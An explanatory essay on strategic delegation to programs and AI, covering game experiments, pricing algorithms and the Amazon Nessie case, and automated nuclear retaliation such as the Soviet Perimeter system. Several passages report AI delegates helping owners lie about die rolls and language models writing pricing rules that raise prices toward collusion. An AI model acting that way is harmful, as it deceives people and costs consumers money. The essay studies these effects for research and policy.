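The main problem with the programs was that they matched contributions to the target poorly. Someone playing directly can see that the account is at 76 before the last round and top it up. A program will do this only if its owner planned for it, so some groups gave far more than they needed to while others fell just short. In the second of two games, groups with programs and three options gave 79.85 on average, almost exactly the target, but any group that fell short failed, even if it missed by only 1.

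These results suggest that an earlier computer model overestimated the benefit of programs. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) simulated a population in which people make mistakes while setting up a program or while playing. Groups with programs did better as long as the chance of a mistake was below about 16% for programs that people set up themselves, or about 45% for ready-made ones. But the model's direct players make random mistakes in every round, whereas people in the online experiment could use later rounds to correct what had gone wrong earlier.

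After the first game, the players in the online experiment learned that they would play again with the same group. Those with programs could see how the others had programmed theirs and rewrite their own in response. But the instructions they saw no longer bound anyone, because every owner could change them before the second game. They were a record of what each player had wanted, much like an AI agent's past behaviour. The second game was also a surprise, so nobody could have written their first program to influence it.

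Players with programs gave more in the second game if their group had failed in the first. Among groups that played directly, those that had failed gave less than those that had succeeded, but only seven had failed, so this comparison is weak. Nothing forced the players with programs to keep trying, so a binding commitment doesn't explain their persistence. Terrucha and her co-authors suggest that people may see a bad result as a programming mistake instead of a betrayal, or that choosing in advance keeps them calmer.

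Only 16 of the 284 people who programmed agents told them to give the same amount whatever the others did, which is the kind of unconditional program that A uses at the bridge. Most wanted a delegate that would respond to the group.

### Deciding in advance without a program

If people behave differently because they decide in advance, they should do so even without a program. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) tested this with 300 people recruited online. Each received offers of only 2 or 3 lottery tickets out of 20. Some answered directly, some programmed an agent to answer, and some stated in advance which offers they would accept.

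People who answered directly accepted 60% of these unfair offers. Those who programmed an agent accepted 45%, and those who decided in advance without one accepted 46%. In this experiment, deciding calmly in advance led people to reject more unfair offers, and programming an agent added nothing to that effect. De Melo and his co-authors argue that people who must set a rule for every possible offer think more about fairness, partly because they want the rule to be consistent.

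A variation on the ultimatum game supports this explanation. In the impunity game, the proposer keeps their own share even if the responder refuses, so refusing hurts only the responder. In another experiment with 198 people, those who programmed an agent accepted fewer unfair offers even in this game. Across both games, they accepted 39% of unfair offers, compared with 62% for people who answered directly. Commitment can't explain why people program an agent to refuse in the impunity game, because the threat of refusal gives the proposer no reason to offer more.

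People also offered slightly more through an agent they had programmed, averaging 7.2 tickets out of 20, compared with 6.4 when they made the offer directly.

None of these experiments could show whether delegation changes an opponent's behaviour, because the opponent was always a script. Participants thought they were dealing with another person or that person's agent, but the script made and accepted offers by fixed rules that did not depend on the participant's program.

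In the fourth experiment, 96 people negotiated the sale of a batch of mobile phones. Some bargained directly, while others taught an agent to bargain for them by giving it example decisions. The agents were firmer, with last demands averaging 484 out of a possible 760 points, compared with 307 for people who bargained directly. But only 23% of the agents reached a deal, compared with 44% of the people who bargained directly.

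The agents' deals would have had to be worth nearly twice as much to make up for this. The scripted buyer conceded very little in each round and couldn't react to firmness, so firmness hurt the agents and had no chance of helping them. A real buyer who saw that an agent would not give in might have offered more, or might have walked away sooner.

In a later study by the same three researchers, 1,225 volunteers facing a social dilemma involving autonomous vehicles cooperated more when they programmed the vehicles ahead of time, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

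Deciding in advance doesn't have this effect in every game. De Melo and colleagues cite work by Brandts and Charness that found no difference between advance and direct decisions in the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken. They also cite studies in which people programmed agents to be more demanding negotiators than they were themselves. The evidence for the effect is therefore strongest in games about whether to accept an unfair split, and an owner can't count on deciding in advance to make a delegate fairer or tougher.

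### Letting the delegate take the blame

Moral distance can make people more selfish when they delegate. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber based on the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to share with another. People who had to act through an agent tended to choose the agents who gave the least, and recipients received less than when people made the decision themselves.

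The recipient in this game has no decision to make, so hiring a mean agent can't change the recipient's behaviour. The motive for hiring one would be much harder to identify in an ultimatum game, where the proposer might hope that the responder would give in, or might simply want somebody else to make an embarrassing offer.

Delegates can also attract the blame. In an experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher, which the same paper describes, more people delegated when players could punish one another, because the punishment shifted to the delegate. The delegates responded by choosing fairer outcomes, and fair outcomes were about as common as they were without delegation. So a delegate hired to do something unpopular may not do it if the delegate is the one who will be punished for it.

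In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about three quarters when they had to write explicit rules for a machine and 12–16% when they could set it a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. There is no rival in this task either, so commitment can't explain the lies.

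The difference between goals and rules may help reconcile these results with the more cooperative ones. Participants in the collective-risk games and in most of de Melo and his co-authors' experiments had to specify what their agents would do, so they could not easily pretend that a bad outcome was someone else's idea. A company that tells a language model to "get the best price you can" is closer to the people who set a goal. No experiment described here compares the two kinds of instruction in a game with a real opponent. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest.

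### When the other player knows that an AI is choosing

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, varied what the opponent knew. They had 2,905 people play five standard two-player games, including the ultimatum game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each pair, ChatGPT could decide for one of the players, who still received the payoff. In some versions, the other player made one choice for facing a human and another for facing ChatGPT. In the rest, the other player made a single choice without knowing which they faced.

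When people knew ChatGPT was choosing, they trusted it less, coordinated with it less reliably and made it lower offers, even though a real person would receive the money. Average expected payoffs fell by 6%, with losses of 3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 10% in the ultimatum game. When people didn't know whether they were facing ChatGPT, they behaved much as they did towards a human, although they expected others to delegate often.

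These players don't seem to have been punishing anyone for delegating, since they were about as generous when the other person had chosen to use ChatGPT as when it had taken over at random. They also treated ChatGPT no better in versions where they knew it based its decisions on its user's answers to seven questions, such as whether the user preferred selfishness or altruism.

Responders want a visible delegate to bring them higher offers, but here the offers were lower. However, the experiment tested visible delegation without visible commitment. Proposers knew only that an AI would decide and had to guess what it would accept, because ChatGPT had the same instructions as the human players and no fixed minimum that proposers could see. Schelling's house buyer gains because the seller knows about the $16,000 limit. A seller who knew only that the buyer had sent an agent might have held out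 for more.

It does suggest that an owner who delegates openly may start at a disadvantage, which the benefit of commitment would have to outweigh. The players seem to have expected this, since they used ChatGPT for 38% of decisions when the other side would know and 42% when it would not. But an owner who gives the delegate a tough instruction cannot hide the delegate without also hiding the commitment.

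People's cooperation with an agent may depend more on how it behaves than on whether it is a machine. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* starts from the common finding that people cooperate less with machines than with one another. It reports that people cooperated with language-model agents as much as with humans when the agents acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically. The result for altruistic agents weakens the case for the AI in Ao and Wu's model that can only cooperate, because its users gain only if enough of the people they meet cooperate in return.

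## Pricing algorithms as commitments

Online shops already let programs set their prices, and many of these programs follow a simple rule, such as charging a little less than a particular competitor. A rule that always undercuts a rival can raise prices at both shops. Shops cut prices partly to win customers from each other, but a shop wins very few if its rival's program follows every cut, so it has less reason to keep its prices low.

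*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) uses a market in which this is easy to work out. Two firms, A and B, sell similar products that cost nothing to supply. Each sells 1 − 0.75 × (its own price) + 0.5 × (the other firm's price) units. If they choose prices at the same time, each charges 1.00 and earns 0.75.

Suppose A installs a program that instantly sets its price 10% below B's. If B charges p, A charges 0.9p, and B sells 1 − 0.3p units. B then maximizes its profit by charging about 1.67, so A charges 1.50. A's profit rises from 0.75 to 1.06 and B's rises to 0.83, while customers pay at least 50% more than before.

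The program is a commitment because A's owner wouldn't freely choose 1.50. When B charges 1.67, A would earn more by charging 1.22. If B expected A to do that, B would charge less too.

The rule raises prices only if B is still choosing its own price. If B installs the same program, each undercuts the other by 10% and prices fall towards zero. Two fixed rules can also push prices up. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, describe how this happened to a book about flies sold on Amazon. One seller's program charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates raised the price by about 27%, until it reached nearly $24 million.

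### Speed and an unchanging rule

Pricing software can let a firm react faster than a rival and apply the same rule through many price changes without anyone changing it. Brown and MacKay show that each advantage has a small effect alone but that the two together have a large one.

Suppose seller B changes its price once an hour, on the hour. Seller A also sets a price on the hour, before it knows B's new one. Fifteen minutes later, A's program detects B's price and can respond, and B can't respond in turn for another 45 minutes. A's speed advantage is the share of the hour that remains after its program reacts, here three quarters. A's owner may be able to rewrite the program's pricing rule at the start of an hour, but usually can't or doesn't. A shop that updates prices daily and rewrites its rule about once a month is close to fully committed.

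The rule specifies a target price for each firm, and A charges its target as long as B charges its own. If B charges anything else, the program charges the price that earns A the most given B's price. This is a mild punishment, since A would want to respond that way even without a rule.

B accepts the target only if no other price would earn it more over the hour. Suppose the target is the cartel price of 2.00, which gives each firm a profit of 1.00. If B cuts its price to 1.20, it earns at a rate of 1.32 for fifteen minutes, then at 0.76 once A's program cuts A's price to 1.07. That averages 0.90 over the hour. No other cut earns more, so B stays at 2.00. If A's program took half an hour to react, B could average 1.04 by charging 1.25, so it would reject the target.

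This works even if B is neither patient nor cooperative. In the model, B cares only about the current hour, which would rule out an ordinary cartel.

The table shows what happens when A's program reacts instantly, when A's rule never changes, and when both are true.

| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
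| Speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Speed and commitment | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| Cartel | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If A can commit to a price but can't react quickly, it sets its price at 1.14 and leaves it there. B raises its price by less than A does and gains more, as in the earlier price-setting example. If A can react quickly but can't commit, its program always sets the most profitable price given B's. B therefore charges 1.14, knowing that a lower price would lead A to lower its price too.

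With both, A can make B charge more than a cartel would, which sends some of B's customers to A. If B cuts its price from 2.15 to 2.00, A's program drops A's price to 1.33, and B's profit falls from 0.76 to 0.33. B's best alternative is to charge 1.14, which also earns it 0.76, so A can't push B any further. Together the firms earn slightly less than a cartel would, and customers are worse off than under one.

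A needs the commitment because a price of 1.93 isn't its best reply to B's 2.15. Its owner could drop the price to 1.38 and earn 1.43 until B next changes its price, but this would be a one-time gain of only 0.22. If B then went back to 1.14, A would lose 0.39 in every later period. An owner who expects to face B for long therefore has a good reason to keep the rule, even if rewriting it is easy.

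A can have the advantage even with imperfect software. If its rule never changes, A earns more than its share of a cartel's profit once its speed advantage passes about 0.5. Below about 0.4, B earns more instead. The effect shrinks slowly as the number of competitors grows. Brown and MacKay find that with ten slower rivals instead of one, prices are still 18% above the competitive level.

### A rival who doesn't know about the program

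So far B has understood A's rule, which is a demanding assumption because companies don't publish their pricing code. Brown and MacKay therefore also study a rival that sees only its own prices and profits. It tries a price, checks whether profit rose or fell, and then moves the price in whichever direction raised profit. Many online retailers run roughly this kind of price experiment.

The undercutting program also works on such a rival. In its best version, A's program charges about 92% of B's price. If B tries 1.00, A charges 0.92 and B earns 0.71. If B tries 1.10, A charges 1.02 and B earns 0.75. B concludes that its customers don't much mind higher prices and keeps raising its price until it reaches 1.73, where B earns 0.87 and A earns 1.07. If A's program can react only halfway through each period, B stops at 1.33. If neither firm had a speed advantage, the same trial and error would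 lead B to 1.00.

In one simulation with a speed advantage of 0.7, prices settled after about 20 periods. Random swings in demand made B's path more erratic, but its average endpoint was the same.

This weakens one of the four conditions for strategic delegation, that the rival can see the commitment before acting. A rival who repeatedly meets the same rule can respond to it correctly without knowing that it exists. However, relying on the rival to learn this way limits which rules A can use. B would learn nothing by experimenting against the harsher rule, which rewards it only at exactly 2.15, because prices just above and below that are very unprofitable for B. Unless B happened to try 2.15, it would settle at 1.14.

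### Prices in real markets

The companies that sell these programs advertise both advantages. One promises that its customers can "set it and forget it", and another says its program reacts to competitors within 90 seconds. It is harder to tell how much the programs have raised prices.

Brown and MacKay (2019) tracked hourly prices for allergy medicines at the category's five largest online retailers. Two could change a price within an hour, one changed prices daily, and two changed them only early on Sunday mornings. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more. The fastest firms also reacted quickly when slower ones changed a price.

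The theory predicts this pattern, since A charges less than B whenever A is much faster. A program that reacts within an hour to a competitor that changes prices once a week has nearly the largest speed advantage possible. But the 30% gap is much larger than the gap of about 10% in the worked example, and slow retailers may charge more for other reasons, such as having loyal customers who don't compare prices. Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the data and estimated that the differences in technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. These figures come from comparing the market with a simulated one, so they depend on the model being accurate.

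Petrol is a useful second case because stations compete with a few neighbours. Assad and co-authors studied German stations as they adopted pricing software, and found that prices changed more often and rose. According to Brown and MacKay, an early version of that study found higher prices in two-station markets only when both stations had adopted the software. If one firm's commitment were enough to raise its rival's price, prices should have risen after the first station adopted the software. The German result fits better with two programs that respond to each other, either because both owners have committed to rules or because the programs are colluding.

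Byrne and co-authors studied petrol prices after a legal settlement stopped one retailer from quickly observing and reacting to its rivals' prices. They found that such differences in speed raise prices, according to Brown and MacKay. This is better evidence for the theory because the settlement changed who could react quickly. It also suggests that regulators may make a market less competitive if they slow down one firm.

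Musolff found Amazon sellers whose programs undercut a rival step by step and then reset to a high price. Brown and MacKay take this as a sign that sellers stick to their rules to some degree. The pattern shows that a rule stayed in place for a while, but the seller may have left it there out of inattention.

Together, the studies support the claim that fast, automatic responses can raise prices, but they provide less evidence about whether owners choose their rules to change what rivals do.

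### Collusion that programs learn

Most research on pricing algorithms has examined whether programs can learn to collude by themselves. In a typical study, two similar programs repeatedly set prices at the same time and adjust according to the profits they earn. They may end up charging high prices and punishing each other for price cuts, although nobody programmed them to. In Brown and MacKay's model, by contrast, a person chooses the pricing rule, only one firm has it, and the other firm can be entirely short-sighted.

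The two also differ in how quickly they could work. A common criticism of the learning studies is that Q-learning, a method in which a program gradually records how profitable each price has been, is slow. Den Boer and co-authors found that it can need tens of thousands of rounds to settle, which would take decades at one price change a day. The experimenting rival in Brown and MacKay's simulation needed about 20 rounds.

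*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) examines programs that estimate demand with a slightly wrong model, then choose the price that looks best. Their errors alone can keep prices above the competitive level, without threats of any kind.

Choosing a learning program and leaving it to run is also a commitment, so the line between learning and commitment can blur. The same paper describes 2025 work by Arunachaleswaran and co-authors in which one firm commits to a program with a standard guarantee that, in the long run, it does about as well as the best fixed price would have done. The program contains no threat, yet if the other firm works out roughly how to profit from it, prices end up above the competitive level.

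### Letting language models write the rules

A firm can also ask a language model to write a fixed pricing rule. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* tested how people and models do this. Two sellers competed for 50 rounds, and in each round the one with the lower price sold one unit. Prices could be any whole number from 2 to 10. Before the first round, each seller chose an opening price and a rule for what to do after winning or losing a sale.

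Suppose both sellers open at 10, keep their price after a win and match the other's price after a loss. They split the sales and earn an average of 5 a round, instead of the 1 they would earn at the lowest price. Neither can gain by switching to another rule. But if both sellers use undercutting rules, the price can fall quickly.

The 966 human participants averaged a price of 3.43 when they had no help. Small changes to the screen raised this average. A warning about price wars brought it to 4.13, and a button that filled in a matching rule, along with advice to open at 10, brought it to 5.28. A chatbot that gave neutral advice made no significant difference.

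Some of this increase came from both sellers getting the same advice. When the researchers replayed first-game rules against sellers who had received no help, the button raised the average price by only 0.63. A company that sells pricing software to competing shops might therefore raise prices more than any one shop could, just by choosing the default setting.

The researchers then gave the task to three open-weight language models and told them to maximise their own profit. Llama 3.3, the oldest, got lower prices than people did. More advanced models mostly chose matching rules with high opening prices, especially when they could reason at length first. Pairs of reasoning models averaged 5.20, about as high as people with the button. Newer models are more capable still, so owners who ask them for a profitable rule may get a cooperative one without asking for it.

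The experiment shows how two fixed rules interact. It doesn't test Brown and MacKay's kind of coercion, which depends on how a rival who is free to adjust responds to a fixed rule. Sellers chose their rules without seeing the other side's and couldn't change anything until the game ended.

### Rivals who would rather fight

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could either set prices themselves or hand them to an algorithm that encouraged collusion. Contrary to what the theory assumes, those who kept control often undercut the algorithm aggressively, even though this didn't pay. The algorithm's users earned less, fewer people chose it over time, and prices ended up lower than they would have been without it.

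The weakest point in Brown and MacKay's example is the extreme case, where B earns 0.76 whether it charges 2.15 or fights by charging 1.14. Fighting would cut A's profit from 1.21 to 0.82, so even a slightly resentful B would do it. With a lower target of 2.00 each, A's owner would earn 1.00 instead of 1.21, but the risk of a price war would be much smaller because B would lose about a quarter of its profit by fighting.

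A large retailer's pricing team may be less spiteful than a participant in an experiment, and a rival's software won't act spitefully unless someone designs it to. The theory is therefore more convincing for markets where the slower firm also relies on data and routine than for two shopkeepers who know each other.

### Why competition law can miss a single firm's rule

Competitors who agree to fix prices break American law, but a firm that acts alone has much more freedom. To prove illegal monopolisation, the government has to show that the firm has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power by anticompetitive conduct. Charging a high price is legal, and so is simply following a competitor's price.

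The firm that undercuts its rival, B, by 10% has no agreement with anyone and may have no monopoly. It can truthfully say it is always cheaper than the competition. B raised its price only because that was profitable.

Newer laws may not cover a retailer that writes its own pricing program, however much the program raises rivals' prices. An amendment to California's antitrust law, in force since January 2026, deals with "common pricing algorithms", which it defines as methods that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data. A program that a retailer writes only for itself appears to fall outside this definition.

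Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act is broader. It bans "unfair methods of competition", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using it against Amazon over a program called Project Nessie.

The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023. Their allegations appear in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024). Amazon had allegedly noticed that many competitors matched its prices even when it raised them. From 2014, its pricing algorithm, Nessie, predicted which products competitors would match a price increase on, and Amazon raised those prices, keeping the higher price if the competitor followed. Amazon allegedly switched Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, turning it off when customers and the media were paying more attention,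 and then paused it.

The FTC says Nessie took more than $1 billion from American households. Amazon replied that this "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool and said it had stopped using Nessie years earlier, Shepardson reported.

As the FTC describes it, Nessie mainly took advantage of other firms' commitments. Competitors had set their prices to follow Amazon's, so Amazon could safely raise prices first. Another alleged policy is closer to a commitment by Amazon itself. Former executive Jeff Wilke reportedly said that Amazon would "never move first" in lowering prices but would match any competitor's change to the penny, and predicted that "prices will go up". Prices also rise in the model. If A's program instantly matches every price B sets, B can't win customers from A by being cheaper, so B's most profitable price is the cartel price of 2.00.

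Amazon argued that it couldn't be liable for how other firms chose to respond to prices it had set alone, and that the complaint alleged no agreement. In September 2024, Judge John Chun let the Nessie claim go ahead. He relied on a 1984 appeals court decision under which matching prices without an agreement can be unfair if the firm had an anticompetitive purpose or no legitimate business reason. He found that the FTC had alleged such a purpose, though at that stage he had to assume that its allegations were true. The law firm BCLP describes this as the first claim under Section 5 alone that a federal court has upheld in over 40 years.

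In March 2025, however, the judge dismissed claims about Nessie that New Jersey and Pennsylvania had brought under state consumer law. He found nothing "unconscionable" in matching rivals' price increases and nothing deceptive in concealing it, according to Law360.

The trial is due to start on 29 March 2027 (MLex, *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*, 2025), and Judge Chun will decide it without a jury. Both sides filed their latest pretrial answers on 25 November, with replies due on 23 December (Rhodes, 2026, in *Price Fixing*). The trial date could still change. Amazon and the FTC have argued over whether delays in a separate California case should push it back (Law360, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*).

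Even if the FTC wins, a test based on purpose will be hard to apply to companies that write less down. The FTC has internal remarks about Nessie and about avoiding price competition. A shop that picked "10% below the cheapest competitor" from a menu would leave no such record, and could say it chose the rule to keep prices low and save staff time.

The prices themselves might offer some evidence. In the opening example, B charged 1.67 and A charged 1.50, about 10% less. If A had taken B's price as fixed, its most profitable price would have been 1.22. When a program regularly undercuts by too little, its owner may be counting on the rival's reaction. To show this, a regulator would need a good estimate of how many customers a deeper cut would have won. Even then, the owner could have undercut too little by mistake.

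Regulators or online marketplaces could instead limit the speed advantage, for example by letting all sellers change prices only at the same moments. Brown and MacKay find that a marketplace would choose such a rule if it gave its customers' interests at least as much weight as its sellers' profits. A marketplace that cared only about sellers' profits would give some sellers faster software. One that sells its own products is also tempted to keep the fastest software for itself.

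## Automated retaliation and the credibility of threats

A state facing a nuclear threat can't test it the way a shop can test a rival's pricing rule, by changing its own price a few times and watching what happens. The state has to judge beforehand whether the other side would really fire, and it often has good reason to doubt it.

Suppose state A threatens to use nuclear weapons if state B attacks A's ally. Losing the ally would do A 10 units of harm. Carrying out the threat would do A 100, because B also has nuclear weapons and would fire back. If B attacks anyway, A is better off accepting the loss, and B can work this out in advance. Charles de Gaulle raised this doubt about American protection when he questioned whether the United States would trade New York for Paris.

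Leaders can make such a threat more believable by putting their missiles on high alert. They can also pass launch authority to lower-ranking officers, as American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in some circumstances. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) point out in *Out of the Loop* that these methods still leave a person to decide whether to fire. Just as the program keeps driver A on course at the bridge, an automatic system would fire without comparing the 100 with the 10.

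B may also doubt that A could retaliate at all. If B's first missiles killed A's leaders or cut their communications, nobody might be able to give the order. A backup that gives the order those leaders would have given protects A's ability to retaliate, but it is strategic delegation only if it would also fire when they would have held back. People who argue for automatic retaliation often confuse a lack of will with a lack of means, and the best-known real system mainly addressed the lack of means.

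### The Soviet Perimeter system

In the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe, Soviet leaders began to fear a "decapitation" strike that would kill them before they could respond. David Hoffman, who wrote a book about the period, described this fear in an interview with Daily Kos (2009). One result of the fear was Perimeter, often called Dead Hand.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes Perimeter as a backup communication system that would use special command missiles to transmit launch orders straight to the silos if the ordinary lines failed. In November 1984, a missile took off from Kapustin Yar, and about forty minutes later an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. Smith (2009) writes in *The Dead Hand* that Western satellites recorded the launches, but they were soon forgotten.

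In peacetime, Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order. In a crisis, the leadership would first send a preliminary command, which made a launch possible and allowed a reserve command post to order one under certain conditions. The post had to confirm nuclear explosions and establish that it had lost both the leadership and the main command post of the General Staff. According to *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), three officers deep in a bunker would then launch the command missiles. Podvig notes that outsiders don't know how much discretion the officers at this post had.

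Some Soviet officials wanted a system that could retaliate without officers. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained in an internal paper that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation was getting too little attention. Under the proposal, leaders would switch the system on in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes Belyakov's paper and says that the Soviet Union never built such a system.

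Former Soviet generals gave conflicting accounts of whether the Soviet Union had automated nuclear retaliation. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes a 1992 interview with General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces. He said that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the command missiles, with "no need for anyone to push a button", although someone would have to switch the system on first. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that General Andrian Danilevich, in the same series of interviews, said the Soviets had found such systems too dangerous and unreliable and had stopped developing them.

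Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that the automatic version lacked support among the leadership and never operated. His account is more convincing, because Belyakov would hardly have complained about neglect if the system had existed. But Belyakov wrote seven years before Korobushin's interview, so his paper can't show what happened later.

Secrecy limited how well even the version with officers could work as a threat. The writer Nicholas Thompson told KPBS (2009) that George Shultz, the American secretary of state when Perimeter went into service, knew nothing about it. The Independent reported that the system became widely known only in the 1990s, after Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, described it in the New York Times.

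Thompson thinks Perimeter was meant mainly to restrain Soviet leaders, rather than to deter Americans. If Soviet radar reported an attack, leaders might have ten minutes to decide whether to fire before they died. If they trusted Perimeter to retaliate after their deaths, they could wait to find out whether the radar had picked up missiles or a flock of geese. On this account, keeping Perimeter secret from Washington didn't interfere with its main purpose.

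The United States had a similar set of rockets for broadcasting launch orders, but a person would still have had to decide to use them, according to TWZ's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*.

### The argument for an American "dead hand"

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed going further than the Soviets had. They worried mainly about how quickly an attack could arrive. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might cut it to six.

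Under their proposal, the president would choose in advance how to respond to various kinds of attack. An AI system would detect an attack, select the matching response and order it. Unlike Perimeter, it could act before a nuclear explosion, based on its own assessment of missiles still in the air.

Lowther and McGiffin also described three alternatives. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles that move by road and rail. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could place missiles near its rivals' borders, to frighten them into arms control talks. They said they mainly wanted the government to respond to shrinking decision time, whichever option it chose.

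This is mostly an argument about speed, though it also depends on rivals believing that the United States could respond in time. Lowther and McGiffin don't suggest that a president would lose the will to retaliate, so their system would mainly do what they expect a president would do with more time.

In *Whither Skynet*, O'Brien (2019) replied that the danger had grown much less than they thought. Russia's new Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile, but it is slower over a long flight, so it gives leaders more warning. Submarines had been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. O'Brien suggested cheaper remedies, including mobile command posts and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. Submarine commanders could also carry letters telling them what to do if the government had been destroyed.

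O'Brien also worried about the information an automatic system would receive. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned AI's success at the board game Go, but a Go program always receives the exact position of every piece. An enemy would try to feed American sensors false data before a nuclear crisis and might destroy many of the sensors during one.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz told Field about another problem: no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so developers would have to train a warning system entirely on simulated attacks. He also doubted that the United States needed the system, because the country could retaliate even after a first strike.

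Keeping a person in charge of an automated warning system doesn't fully solve the problem, because people tend to trust machines. Field describes a study of pilots who said they wouldn't believe an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they believed it anyway, and afterwards told the researchers there had been other evidence.

In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that several missiles were on their way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged the alarm to be false and told his superiors. He often gets the credit for preventing a nuclear war, but by Podvig's account he was not the only safeguard, because Soviet leaders would normally have waited for explosions on their own territory before ordering a launch. An automated system that fires while the missiles are still in the air would remove both safeguards.

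False alarms can easily cancel out the benefit of a more credible threat. In the earlier example, suppose there is a 5% chance each year that B attacks A's ally while a person controls A's weapons. A would not retaliate, so its expected loss is 0.5. If a visible automatic system cut the chance of an attack to 0.1%, A's expected loss would fall to 0.1, even though A would now lose 100 if B attacked. But A would also lose 100 from a mistaken launch. A 0.4% chance of one each year, or one every 250 years, would cancel the whole gain, and nobody can test a system for that long. The research organisation RAND lists Russia's Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main routes to accidental nuclear war.

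### A survey of the British public and MPs

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes people more likely to believe that a leader would carry out a nuclear threat. They focused on threats made by an aggressor, which many scholars think don't work.

In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and President Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Participants first read a vague warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons, then an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO crossed this red line. In one version, Putin would decide whether to fire, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the NATO action. Participants learned that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order and, in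 the automated version, that the system was on.

The table shows how people's answers differed when the explicit threat was automated.

| | First public study | Second public study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
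| Perceived chance of accidental use | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The first study, in September 2023, stated that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The second, in February 2024, left out that sentence because a real system might have an override. Automation still made the threat more credible, but the fall in support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant.

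Explicit threats changed participants' views even without automation. After the vague warning, 35% of participants in the first study thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon, compared with 56% after an explicit threat, whether or not it was automated. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Explicit threats also increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, so a threat that works now may leave Russia facing a better-armed rival later. Automating the threat had no significant further effect on these views.

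The accident figures complicate the theory. A threat deters a rival by leaving it worse off if it crosses the line than if it doesn't. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of a launch by about 12 percentage points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 points even if it didn't. Crossing the line therefore added no more risk than it did without automation. Yet people were more opposed to crossing it, and the share who were strongly opposed rose from 10.9% to 20%. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could encourage people to back down. This makes sense if people think backing down would end the crisis and get the system switched off.

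The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because they became less willing to cross the line even though they didn't think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two possible explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so chosen the safer option. Since their average estimate barely changed, this would mean they disliked the uncertainty itself. Or MPs may have thought voters would more readily forgive them for giving in to an unprecedented machine. In that case, automation would help the side making the threat by giving its opponents an excuse to back down, even if nobody found the threat more credible.

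The effect on MPs is also uncertain. Nine percentage points is about 10 or 11 of the 117 MPs. If automation made no difference, a fall as large as the one observed on the full seven-point scale of support would appear by chance about 4% of the time, and a change that large in either direction about 8% of the time.

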